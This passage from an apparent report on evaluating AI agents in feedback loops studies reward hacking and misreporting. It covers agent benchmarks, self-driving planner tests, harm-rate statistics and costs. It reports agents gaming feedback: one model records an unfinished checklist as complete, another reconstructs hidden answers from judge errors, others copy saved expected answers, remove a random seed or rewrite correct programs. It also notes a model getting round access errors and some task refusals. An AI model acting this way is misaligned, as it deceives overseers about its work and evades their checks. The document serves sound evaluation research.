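The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the context, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. The first accounted for 83% of the total. This effect did not shrink when the neutral reply was as long as the error message, so the message's length wasn't responsible. When the context contained a different failed call instead, most of the increase disappeared, even though the two calls shared most of their words.

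In these models, most of the harm came from the agent's own output returning to its context, and little came from the environment's response. On program-repair tasks, real Python error messages pushed them slightly away from the failed program, but the models' tendency to copy it was far stronger.

Gumaan then let one of the models, with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks. Under the standard harness, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Preventing the model from writing the same text again cut this to 8%. Deleting the failed call and its error message raised it to 80%. This returned the model to the exact context that had led to the failure, and because the harness always chose the most probable word, the model made the same call again.

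The model solved 42% of the tasks under the standard harness. Preventing it from repeating itself left that rate unchanged, partly because it often wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a call.

These models are far smaller than the ones in commercial agents, and the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. A straight-line extrapolation implies that the effect would vanish at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan advises against relying on the estimate.

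### Rankings that change with the number of turns

If feedback affects some agents more than others, a single-turn test could rank them wrongly. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 72 tasks from real software projects. A simulated developer reports a bug, and the harness runs the project's tests after every turn. If the bug remains, the developer sends another message based on the agent's reply and the test results. Fifty tasks contain one bug and allow five turns, and the other 22 contain two linked bugs and allow eight.

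The order of the four leading agents changed as the number of turns grew:

| Agent | Solved by turn 1 | By turn 3 | By turn 5 | By turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-6 Astra went from last to first, but it finished only one task ahead, with 59 against 58 for two of the others. Across all eleven agents, Wu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in only five of the 55 pairs on the first turn and only five at the end. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused some tasks, which counted as failures and limited how high it could score. The data support the narrower conclusion that Fable's large early lead disappeared.

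A larger budget can cause some of this without any feedback. Fable might solve the easier tasks on the first attempt and have little chance on the rest, while GPT-6 Astra has a moderate chance on nearly every task. More independent attempts would then let GPT-6 Astra catch up.

But independent attempts probably don't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's rise. An agent that solves 12.5% of tasks on its first try would solve at most 49% within five independent tries, and fewer if its chances vary from task to task. GPT-6 Astra solved 77.8%. Part of the excess comes from the design, because agents need extra turns to reach the second bug in a two-bug task. But even if GPT-6 Astra solved all 22 of those tasks by turn five, and its nine first-turn successes were all among the other 50, its expected total from independent tries would be only about 74%. This is close to the actual result, but assuming that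 it solved every two-bug task favors the independent-tries explanation.

The agent's chances seem to have improved after the first turn. It may have learned from feedback on its own work, or benefited from new information the developer supplied, or both. The opening message is often vague, and later messages add symptoms and guesses about the cause, some of which would have helped an agent whatever it had done so far. On a separate set of 42 tasks with complete bug reports and a single turn, Fable again came first with 78.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 61.9%. This suggests that Fable would still have led with full information at the start, although the tasks were different.

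Wu and colleagues also ran a comparison that holds the budget fixed. Four agents attempted the 50 one-bug tasks with two kinds of simulated developer. The clear developer always described the symptom precisely and suggested the right cause. The dynamic developer's style changed from turn to turn in patterns taken from real sessions, and included vague complaints and wrong guesses. An agent that solves a task on turn k of a possible K scores (K + 1 − k)/K, so with five turns it gets 1 for success on the first turn, 0.2 for success on the fifth and 0 for failure. (A turn in which the agent doesn't edit any code counts as half a turn.)

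| Agent | Clear developer | Dynamic developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Both columns had the same turn limit, so the differences, if they are more than chance, come from what the developer wrote. With the dynamic developer, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.076 lower and Claude Opus 5 only 0.020 lower, while Kimi K3 scored higher. The ranking of the four agents did not change.

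Even this comparison doesn't isolate feedback, because the two developers' messages differ from the start. A single-turn test with clear and vague bug reports might find some of the same differences. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter could keep the opening message and the number of turns, but take the developer's later messages from another agent's session on the same task. If GPT-6 Astra still caught up with Fable, the extra turns and information would be enough to explain the change in ranking. If it fell behind, its progress must have depended on replies to its own work.

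## What driving tests show about when fixed tests predict

Researchers can check whether a fixed test predicts behaviour in a loop by scoring the same systems both ways and comparing the results. Self-driving researchers have done this since at least 2018 with planners, programs that compute a car's path over the next few seconds.

### Two ways to score a planner

In open-loop scoring, a planner receives the situation at one moment of a recorded human drive and plans a path. The evaluator then measures the path error, usually the average distance between the planned path and the human's over several seconds. The car never drives the planned path, and the next input comes from the recording regardless of the plan, so open-loop scoring is a fixed-input evaluation.

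In closed-loop scoring, the planner drives a simulated car. The car moves a short way along the planned path, the simulator computes what the planner would see from there, and the planner plans again, often ten times a second. The score depends on how the car drove, for example whether it crashed, left the road or made progress.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored planners both ways on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

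| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a fixed rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small learned network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human drive, replayed | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of the three planners but drove the worst. PDM-Closed probably benefits somewhat from choosing its paths with a score similar to the simulator's, but IDM doesn't use such a score and still drove far better than PDM-Open.

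### Why the scores disagree

Open-loop scoring marks valid alternatives as errors. In one of Dauner and colleagues' scenarios, IDM took a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road. The distance between the lanes lowered its open-loop score.

In the same scenario, PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly at first. But within half a second of simulated driving, it was extrapolating its own small errors, and it eventually left the road. This compounding of errors is behind the quadratic worst case in imitation learning, and average error doesn't measure it. A car that steers one degree too far left and then one degree too far right has the same average error as a car that always steers one degree too far left, but only the first stays in its lane. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models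 with identical prediction error could drive very differently.

Recorded traffic also can't react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car cutting in closely ahead of another, which looks safe if the other car keeps to its recorded path, but a real driver might brake or swerve. In the table, the replayed human drive's score drops from 94 to 80 when the traffic reacts, presumably because a replayed car can't adjust to traffic that departs from the recording. But the planners' scores barely change, so reactions explain little of the disagreement in this test. The reacting cars all follow the IDM rule, which may be too simple for the test to show much about the effect of reactions.

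Sometimes the open-loop score measures something that has no effect on the driving. nuPlan's steering controller uses only the first two seconds of each eight-second path. Dauner and colleagues therefore kept the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and let a learned network correct the rest. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop scores stayed at 92 and 93.

Easy inputs add to the problem. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner that received data such as the car's speed and past path, but no camera images or laser scans. On nuScenes, a popular set of recordings, it matched planners that used such images or scans. In about 75% of nuScenes scenes, the car simply drives straight.

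### A fixed score designed to match the loop

*NAVSIM* (2024) makes the case that a well-chosen fixed test can stand in for a loop. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simulator then moves the car along this path among the recorded traffic. The planner gets no feedback, so its inputs remain fixed, but the score measures driving quality instead of resemblance to a human driver:

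PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Otherwise both are normally 1. EP measures progress along the route, TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92, while a path that leaves the drivable area scores 0.

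*NAVSIM* also selects harder inputs. A car that kept its speed and direction scored 79% on the full recordings but 22% on the selected scenes. Human drivers scored 91% on the full recordings and 95% on the selected scenes.

*NAVSIM* tested the score by running 151 planners of five types in nuPlan. For every type, the PDM score tracked closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The match improved when the closed-loop runs lasted four seconds instead of fifteen, as one would expect if errors build up over time.

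The agreement is partly by design, because the PDM score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop measure. This is a fair way to build a fixed test, but the result may not hold for a loop with different rules. *NAVSIM* also states that a high PDM score doesn't always mean a high closed-loop score.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the PDM score with a separate loop, Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, so a planner that finishes a route but hits one vehicle gets 60 out of 100. They took the results from published papers and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

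ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's ranks on the two tests.

The reported correlation between path error and driving performance is ρ = −0.36 over seven planners, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). A perfect predictor would give −1, since less error should mean better driving. The published figures actually give about −0.14, but this doesn't change the conclusion. With only seven planners, the result can't show that path error is useless as a predictor. By a standard approximation, a reported −0.36 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.9 and +0.6.

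The PDM score did much better over eight planners:

| Planner | PDM score (rank) | Driving score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) |

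The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or 0.90 (p = 0.002). The same approximation puts the true value between about 0.5 and 0.98.

The two correlations come from different sets of planners and slightly different scoring rules, so they aren't strictly comparable. UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both sets. The PDM score ranks these three correctly, and path error ranks them in reverse order.

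Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score (0.83). Avoiding collisions reached only 0.45, probably because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, and a fixed test can't do much to rank systems on something that nearly all of them pass.

### Why SafeDrive fell in the ranking

The planner in *SafeDrive* (2026) predicts which road users it might endanger, and when, before it chooses a path. It had the best safety results of the eight planners in the fixed test but came fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution. A slightly slow car loses little over four seconds, but on a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through roadworks, similarly notes that replaying a recording can't reveal a trade-off between safety and progress, because the recording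 fixes how far the car gets.

Caution is a poor explanation for SafeDrive's result in the loop, although it can lower a planner's score there. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt overtook SafeDrive in the loop even though both had made less progress in the fixed test (82.3 and 81.8, against SafeDrive's 84.3). Wang and colleagues also state that the driving scores from the loop leave out penalties for slow driving. *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) reports that its planner scored 65.9 with those penalties and 73.9 without them, a larger difference than the 7 points between that planner and SafeDrive.

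SafeDrive beat both other planners on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and progress, and all three had nearly perfect comfort scores. Reweighting the parts of the PDM score therefore could not correct the order. The closed-loop test may measure something the fixed score omits, such as recovery from the planner's own errors. Or the published results may not be fully comparable, because the planners differ in sensors and training. Most driving scores also come from a single run, and repeating a run can change the score by about 5 points.

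### Inputs for a car that has drifted

A fixed test can include some of the situations that a planner's errors would lead to. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* by rendering about a dozen artificial views for each recorded scene in advance. The views were from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, some up to two metres to one side and others further ahead or behind.

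The planner first plans a path from the real scene, and then one from each artificial view. A view that starts at position x gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ²),

where x̂ is the end of the planner's first path and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The views closest to where the planner would have ended up therefore count most. The final score is the score on the real scene times the weighted average over the views. The inputs never change, but the weights approximate the planner's induced distribution.

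Across 83 planners, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results from eight-second runs. A similar score without the artificial views reached 0.83, and path error showed almost no correlation. Most of the improvement over path error therefore came from using a better metric, and a smaller part came from the artificial views, which covered drifted positions. The test needed 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in the simulator, but preparing each scene took one to two hours of computing.

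Cao and colleagues also showed that drift itself lowers a planner's score. One planner scored 62.3 on real scenes and 61.0 on artificial copies rendered from the same positions, so the rendering had little effect. It scored 44.2 on copies rendered from the displaced positions.

### Planners of the same design

Many of the early comparisons set learned planners against rule-based ones. For the self-driving company Waymo's 2025 report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues instead trained a single design at many sizes. As they used more computation for training, path error and closed-loop failures both fell along curves of similar shape. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between fixed and closed-loop results because the planners they compared differed in design, size and training goal.

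They also adjusted every planner to be about equally assertive, which removed one reason the two scores might differ. They counted it as a failure if a planner got much further or much less far than the human driver, so the closed-loop score itself partly rewards imitation.

A fixed test can give misleading results even when the planners it compares are closely related. In *Continual Drive* (November 2026), Li, Mao and colleagues studied what happens when developers update a planner already in service. They trained a planner called PlanTF further on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another. Four training methods, each run three times with a different order or random seed, gave 12 updated versions.

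Six of the 12 planners had lower path error than the original, but all 12 had worse driving scores and pass rates in closed-loop tests, with both recorded and reacting traffic. A developer who released any update that reduced path error would have released six planners that drove worse by every closed-loop measure.

Yet path error ranked the 12 updates in much the same order as the closed-loop score did (ρ = 0.77). The two findings are compatible, because a measure can rank the updates correctly and still misplace the original among them. With a second planner, path error also identified the four updates that had failed badly. For one of these, the error rose from 3.0 to 11.2 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.82 to 0.32 on a scale of 0 to 1. Li, Mao and colleagues recommend using open-loop tests to detect such failures and closed-loop tests to decide on a release.

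The 12 results are weaker evidence than 12 independent failures, because the updates share a starting planner and a set of only 56 scenarios. Many of the individual losses are within the margin of error. In one run, for example, path error over eight seconds improved by 1.5 metres while the closed-loop score fell by 0.074, but the 95% interval for that fall includes zero. All four PlanTF updates tested on a larger set of 630 scenarios also scored below the original planner.

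### How far the lesson carries over

In these studies, fixed tests predicted closed-loop results best when they measured the same qualities that closed-loop tests score and compared similar planners. PlanTF and its updated versions were similar, but path error was only roughly right about the order of the updates and was misleading about the original. Another fixed test used a suitable measure but ranked SafeDrive incorrectly among less similar planners.

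Resampling is the nearest equivalent for language models. Williams and colleagues validated it against real use, but mainly with models that behaved similarly. The driving studies used simulators as their standard, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about performance on real roads.

Driving is also an easier case than conversation. Given a planned path, the laws of motion determine fairly well where the car will be four seconds later, but no comparable law determines what a user will write after reading a reply. A drifting car differs from the recording mainly in position, direction and speed, so a dozen extra views can cover the likely errors. A conversation can go off course in far more ways. Once a car is back in its lane, little trace of the error remains, whereas a language model's earlier mistakes may remain in its input.

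People also largely agree on what a crash is, and a simulator can detect one automatically. It is much harder to say when encouraging replies have made a user unhealthily dependent on a model. Coding is closer to driving, because hidden tests give a clear result and software responds according to fixed rules. Researchers could score a few dozen coding agents both on saved histories and in live loops, then check whether scores on the saved histories rank the agents correctly and show whether each new version improves on the last.

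## Choosing the rounds, the kinds of feedback and the number of runs

An evaluator who builds a live loop has to make five decisions before the first run. We can illustrate them with the hypothetical email agent, which writes one subject line a day and reads the click rates for its earlier ones.

1. Name the objective and a separate measure of harm. The agent's objective is a high click rate. The harm measure could be the share of subject lines that readers who don't know the click rates consider deceptive. If the click rate served as both, every successful deception would count as an improvement.
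2. Choose the feedback. The agent could see one click rate a day, a rate for each group of customers, or the customers' complaints.
3. Fix the number of rounds and the stopping rule. Three emails would show none of this agent's harm and ten would show most of it. An evaluator who decides when to stop after seeing the results can stop wherever they look best.
4. Add control arms, which are sets of runs that differ from the main runs in one respect. One arm could show the agent click rates from another agent's emails, which keeps the length the same. Another could leave out the instruction to raise the click rate.
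5. Record both the objective and the harm in every round. The final figures alone can't show when the two began to diverge.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, has a useful method for the last step. The agent can submit its work to a hidden judge and read the feedback. At fixed intervals, the harness also has the judge score a copy of the agent's work. The agent never sees these scores, so the evaluator gets a full curve without giving the agent extra feedback. A harm measure should be hidden in the same way, because an agent that can see it may treat it as another score to raise.

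### What each kind of feedback can bring out

A loop can bring out only behaviour that its feedback gives the model some reason or opportunity for:

| Feedback | What it can bring out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | Anything that raises the score, honest or not | After a low reward, GPT-4o-mini recorded an unfinished checklist as complete |
| Written criticism | Changes that satisfy the critic and nobody else | A model judge kept giving high marks to essays that human readers liked less |
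| Tool errors | Repeating the failed call or getting round a block | GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to get round barriers such as access errors |
| User reactions | Giving way by small steps | Models planned something impossible after a series of small requests |
| Other agents' moves | Copying them, or competing unfairly | A shop that loses customers to a rival's false claims might start making its own |
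| Rare or faulty observations | Acting on a false report | Models rewrote correct programs to satisfy false test results |

The amount of detail in the feedback also matters. *EdgeBench* describes a task, tried during development, in which agents had to predict the flow of a fluid and the judge reported the size of the error on each hidden case. If an agent submits 0 for a case and the error is 3, the answer is either 3 or −3, and a second submission shows which. Over more than 400 submissions, one agent used the errors to reconstruct the hidden answers. Its table of answers got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission based on physics got 0.165.

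The team revised or dropped the tasks with such loopholes, which makes sense for a test of ability. An evaluator who wants to measure reward hacking should instead keep whatever detail the agent would get in real use.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, measured the effect of more detailed feedback in a related setting, where developers keep submitting models to the same leaderboard. Their simulated attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two language models and used the feedback to build a final entry. With the simpler feedback, the attacker learned only about new records for the overall score, while with the richer feedback it saw the score on each task for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task.

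The final entry often ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials with the plainer feedback and 95.2% with the richer feedback, averaged over four benchmarks. The attack was deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same thing happens in ordinary development. An agent that sees a separate score for each criterion could exploit its feedback in a similar way, but the attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than most agents make.

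Seeing other agents' choices may affect an agent less than one would expect, at least in a simple task. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. Showing some agents a summary of their peers' recent choices had no detectable effect on how often they took the smaller reward, although 5.0% of those that took it cited their peers' behaviour as the reason. The agents weren't competing, so the result is only weak evidence of how rivals would affect each other.

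An evaluator can study a rare observation by planting it in every run and correcting for its real frequency afterwards. For example, if a tool returns a false result once in 1,000 rounds, only about 1% of ten-round runs will include one. If harm follows in 30% of runs with a planted false result, then harm would occur this way in about 0.3% of real runs.

### Proposals for broader tests

Several groups have proposed ways to broaden closed-loop tests. *EdgeBench* recommends combining quick checks that the agent runs itself with slower, more authoritative feedback on submitted work. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes that experts write traps, scoring rules and audit rules in advance. A program made by Bousetouane's company can then reuse them in long adversarial conversations. One advantage of this proposal is that it separates judges' opinions from facts that a program can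 check in the record. For example, if an agent says that it logged a transaction but never called the logging tool, the evaluator can establish the failure without a judge's opinion.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) argues for varying the starting conditions. It tested a program that repeats the actions from a successful run without using any input from the screen. On benchmarks that always start from the same state, this program succeeded more often than the advanced model whose actions it copied, but it failed when the starting state varied. A test can therefore have a working feedback loop and still give a high score to a system that ignores the feedback.

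*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes that designers document whether they evaluated a system on fixed or changing data, and in simulation or with real users, and explain how far the results support conclusions about the system in use.

### A loop with three roles

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UniClawBench*, built a closed-loop test from 400 everyday computer tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who planted false test results.) The tasks use real software, and many use live websites. The loop has three roles:

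- The executor is the agent under test. It sees only the task and the files and tools that come with it.
- The supervisor sees everything the executor did, as well as a hidden scoring guide. It gives a score and one of three verdicts: pass, fail or continue.
- The user simulator sees the executor's visible work and the verdict, but not the scoring guide. If the verdict is "continue", it writes the next message to the executor.

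The separation prevents the simulated user from giving away the answer. Another program edits the simulated user's message before it reaches the executor. In one task, the executor had to find five images with clear usage rights in the Library of Congress, and it was not allowed to just take the first five search results. Its first attempt scored 0.65, partly because the supervisor thought it had broken that rule. After a message from the simulated user, its second attempt scored 0.96 and passed.

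Three experts graded 50 runs to check the supervisor. The supervisor's pass-or-fail decisions matched the experts' majority vote in 92% of the runs. Its finer scores agreed less closely with the experts' (correlation 0.71). The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 47.5% of the tasks, and performance generally improved after follow-up messages.

The benchmark measures success, so some of its rules would have to change in a test for harm. It allows at most two follow-up messages, so a harm that takes more user reactions to develop can't appear, although the executor may use tools many times between messages. The run ends as soon as the task passes, so the evaluator never sees what the agent would do next. A run that exceeds its time limit receives the best score from any completed turn, which could hide a late decline. The simulated user continues only when the supervisor has found a fault.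 A real user might praise faulty work, and the agent could learn from the praise.

### What counts as a round

Evaluators measure the length of a run in several ways, and the choice can change a comparison. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) notes that most tests of automated research count iterations, model calls or requests for a score. Clock time is simple to measure, but it includes delays unrelated to the model, and a team of agents working in parallel can do more in an hour than one agent. The paper therefore counts all the tokens the models read and write.

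Tokens measure effort fairly well, but harm that depends on feedback should depend more on how many responses the model has received. An agent could use a million tokens on one long calculation and get no feedback. In Prasad and colleagues' tests, agents decided when to check their public score, so two runs that lasted equally long could have different numbers of rounds. It is best to fix the number of responses for the main comparison and also report tokens and time.

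Measuring quality after only one number of rounds isn't enough, because the trend may change direction as rounds are added. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a method that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In some cases, true quality fell or stayed flat as the number of answers grew, then suddenly rose. The method sampled repeatedly without feedback, but a feedback loop that keeps the best version so far also selects on a proxy score.

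### Measuring harm by round

Let qₜ be the chance that a trajectory has its first harm in round t, given that it has had none before. The share of trajectories with any harm by round t is then

Fₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

If the chance is a constant 2% per round, Fₜ reaches 18% by round ten and 64% by round fifty. The cumulative curve rises steeply even though the model behaves the same way in every round. To show that a clean run becomes more likely to turn harmful as it goes on, qₜ itself has to rise. It does so for the email agent:

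| Round | Constant 2%: any harm so far | Constant 2%: rate among clean runs | Email agent: any harm so far | Email agent: rate among clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 7 | 13.2% | 2.0% | 45.6% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 76.8% | 26.5% |

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the same per-round rate to study models that abandon a correct answer under pressure over eight rounds. It keeps only conversations that start with a right answer. A harm test can likewise keep only conversations that start with a harmless response, to separate harm that follows feedback from harm that a single-turn test would have found.

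In Bogdanov and colleagues' experiment, the cumulative share of agents that had taken the early reward rose, while the share of remaining agents taking it at each step fell. Across 84,540 runs, 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first step and 17.6% had taken it by the end, but over the last 19 steps only about 0.7% of the remaining agents took it at each step. The experiment is useful mainly as an illustration of the measures, because the eight models were mostly small and are now old, and taking a reward early isn't harmful.

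The rate can fall even if agents don't become safer with experience. Suppose that half of all runs have a 10% chance of harm in every round and the other half have none. The overall rate is 5% in round one but only 2.8% by round ten, because most of the risky runs have already had their first harm and no longer count. In Bogdanov and colleagues' data, some models failed mostly at the start, while two became more likely to fail again near the end. Evaluators should therefore plot the rate separately for each model and kind of task. Differences between runs can't produce a rising rate if each run's own rate is constant, so a rise is better evidence that the risk within runs is changing, though longer inputs or harder requests could still be the cause.

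Runs often end at different times, which complicates the calculation. Suppose that 100 runs begin, five show harm in round one, and ten others finish their task and stop. Of the 85 that go on to round two, four show harm. Dividing nine by 100 gives 9%, but the ten finished runs had no chance to show harm in round two. The Kaplan–Meier method, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses to find when conversations first become unsafe, multiplies the shares that stay clean among the runs still going:

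1 − (95/100) × (81/85) = 9.5%.

The method assumes that the runs that stopped would have been as risky as the ones that continued. This may be false if agents finish early when honest work succeeds and keep going when it fails.

The time to first harm summarises the same data in a single number. For the email agent, the median is the eighth email. If fewer than half of the runs show harm, there is no median, but the evaluator can still report the average number of rounds before the first harm, counted up to a fixed limit.

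None of these measures counts repeated harm. Roth and colleagues found that an agent that had hacked one game almost always hacked the next, so the average harm per round can keep rising after the rate of first harms has levelled off. Evaluators need both figures to tell whether more runs are causing harm or the same runs are causing more of it.

The gap between the proxy score and true quality shows how misleading the proxy has become. In one example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found saved results from earlier tests, copied the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. With the saved files and the tools removed, the same method scored 68.1%, a gap of 31.9 percentage points. Across six sets of cases, scores without the exploit ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%, so the gap varied widely behind the same perfect score.

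Evaluators should plot the current score as well as the best so far, because the best score can never fall. During the development of *EdgeBench*, an agent playing the game NetHack made 311 submissions with an average score of 484 and a best of 1,501. The agent had removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more, which gave it a better chance of getting a high score by luck.

### How many runs are enough

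If n independent runs show no harm, the true share of harmful runs could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

with 95% confidence. This is roughly 3/n. For 30 clean runs, the limit is 9.5%, because a model that does harm in 9.5% of its runs would pass such a test only one time in 20. A model that does harm in 2% of its runs would pass more than half the time. Bousetouane's study made 470 runs of 50 turns each, or 23,500 turns in all, but only ten runs for each combination of agent, task area and evaluator. If all ten runs are free of some failure, its true rate could still be 26%. The study reports the median of the ten results, which is reasonable for typical quality but may not move if three or four runs go badly wrong.

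Adding rounds to each run doesn't solve this problem. Thirty runs of 50 rounds contain 1,500 rounds, and if these were independent, a clean result would limit the rate to about 0.2% per round. But rounds in the same run share a history. Let ρ be the correlation between any two rounds of the same run. For estimating the average harm per round, 30 runs of m rounds are worth about

30m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

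independent rounds. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,500 rounds are worth only about 59. At ρ = 1, they are worth 30, one for each run. Since the correlation is usually unknown, the safe sample size is the number of trajectories. Even separate runs may not be fully independent, because 300 runs of the same ten tasks reveal little about an eleventh task.

Showing that harm becomes more likely over time takes more runs than showing that it occurs. Suppose that 2% of the runs that are still clean have their first harm in each of rounds one to five, and 4% in each of rounds six to ten. With 100 runs, about ten would have their first harm in the early rounds and 17 in the later ones. That difference of seven typically varies by about five through chance, so the evaluator would often miss the doubling. With 400 runs, the expected difference is about 28 and the typical chance variation is about ten,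 which is usually enough to detect the doubling.

### What long runs cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of less than $2 per run. Using cost data from the same project, Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a median of $3.26 per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which is based on real software bugs. Costs ranged from $0.08 per task for the cheapest agent to $32 for the most expensive. Longer tests cost more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running one agent on SWE-bench Multimodal once can cost more than $2,200.

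Costs can grow faster than the number of rounds because the model rereads its history each round. If every round adds 2,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole history, ten rounds require 110,000 input tokens and 50 rounds require 2.55 million, about 23 times as many. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of judgements about scientific ideas, often found this kind of growth when it raised the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50.

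Harnesses reduce the cost by condensing long histories, and companies charge less for text that the model has recently processed. *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices for four models, and for three of them this cached input costs a tenth of the full price. In UniClawBench, Claude Opus 4.8 read 0.78 million tokens and wrote 16,400 per task with the most successful harness. At *TraceBench*'s prices for the older Claude Opus 4.6, that comes to $4.31 without caching and $0.80 if all the input is cached. One pass through the 400 tasks would cost about $320 to $1,700, plus the cost of the supervisor and the simulated user.

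Time can be a tighter limit than money. A UniClawBench run takes 17.4 minutes on average, so the 400 tasks take 116 hours if run one after another. *EdgeBench* gives each agent 12 hours per task and repeats each task three times, for a total of 4,824 hours, or 201 days, per model. Evaluators can run tasks in parallel, but they still have to pay for the machines. Faster models would help only partly. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that the environment, rather than the model under test, took about 34% of the time on one agent benchmark and 41% on another.

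Long runs are also interrupted more often. During the *EdgeBench* tests, GPT-5.4 had many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours. Server problems could therefore cause a drop in a model's later scores, so evaluators should record interruptions along with the results.

The price of a clean result depends heavily on the length of the run:

| Runs with no harm | Highest plausible harm rate (95%) | Cost at $3.26 per run | Machine time at 12 hours per run |
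|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | $33 | 120 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | $98 | 360 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | $326 | 1,200 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | $978 | 3,600 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $9,780 | 36,000 hours |

These figures are for one model and one arm. Adding two control arms of the same size would triple them. A large company can easily afford even the last row for short coding tasks, but for day-long tasks or simulations of a whole year in business, ruling out harm that occurs in one run in a thousand is impractical for almost everyone.

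### Screening before the long runs

Ndzomga proposes a staged approach to measuring ability: use a reduced set of tasks for routine comparisons and the full set for new benchmarks, periodic checks and major advances in what models can do. The reduced set contains only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The best selection method ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even when the agents had an unfamiliar harness.

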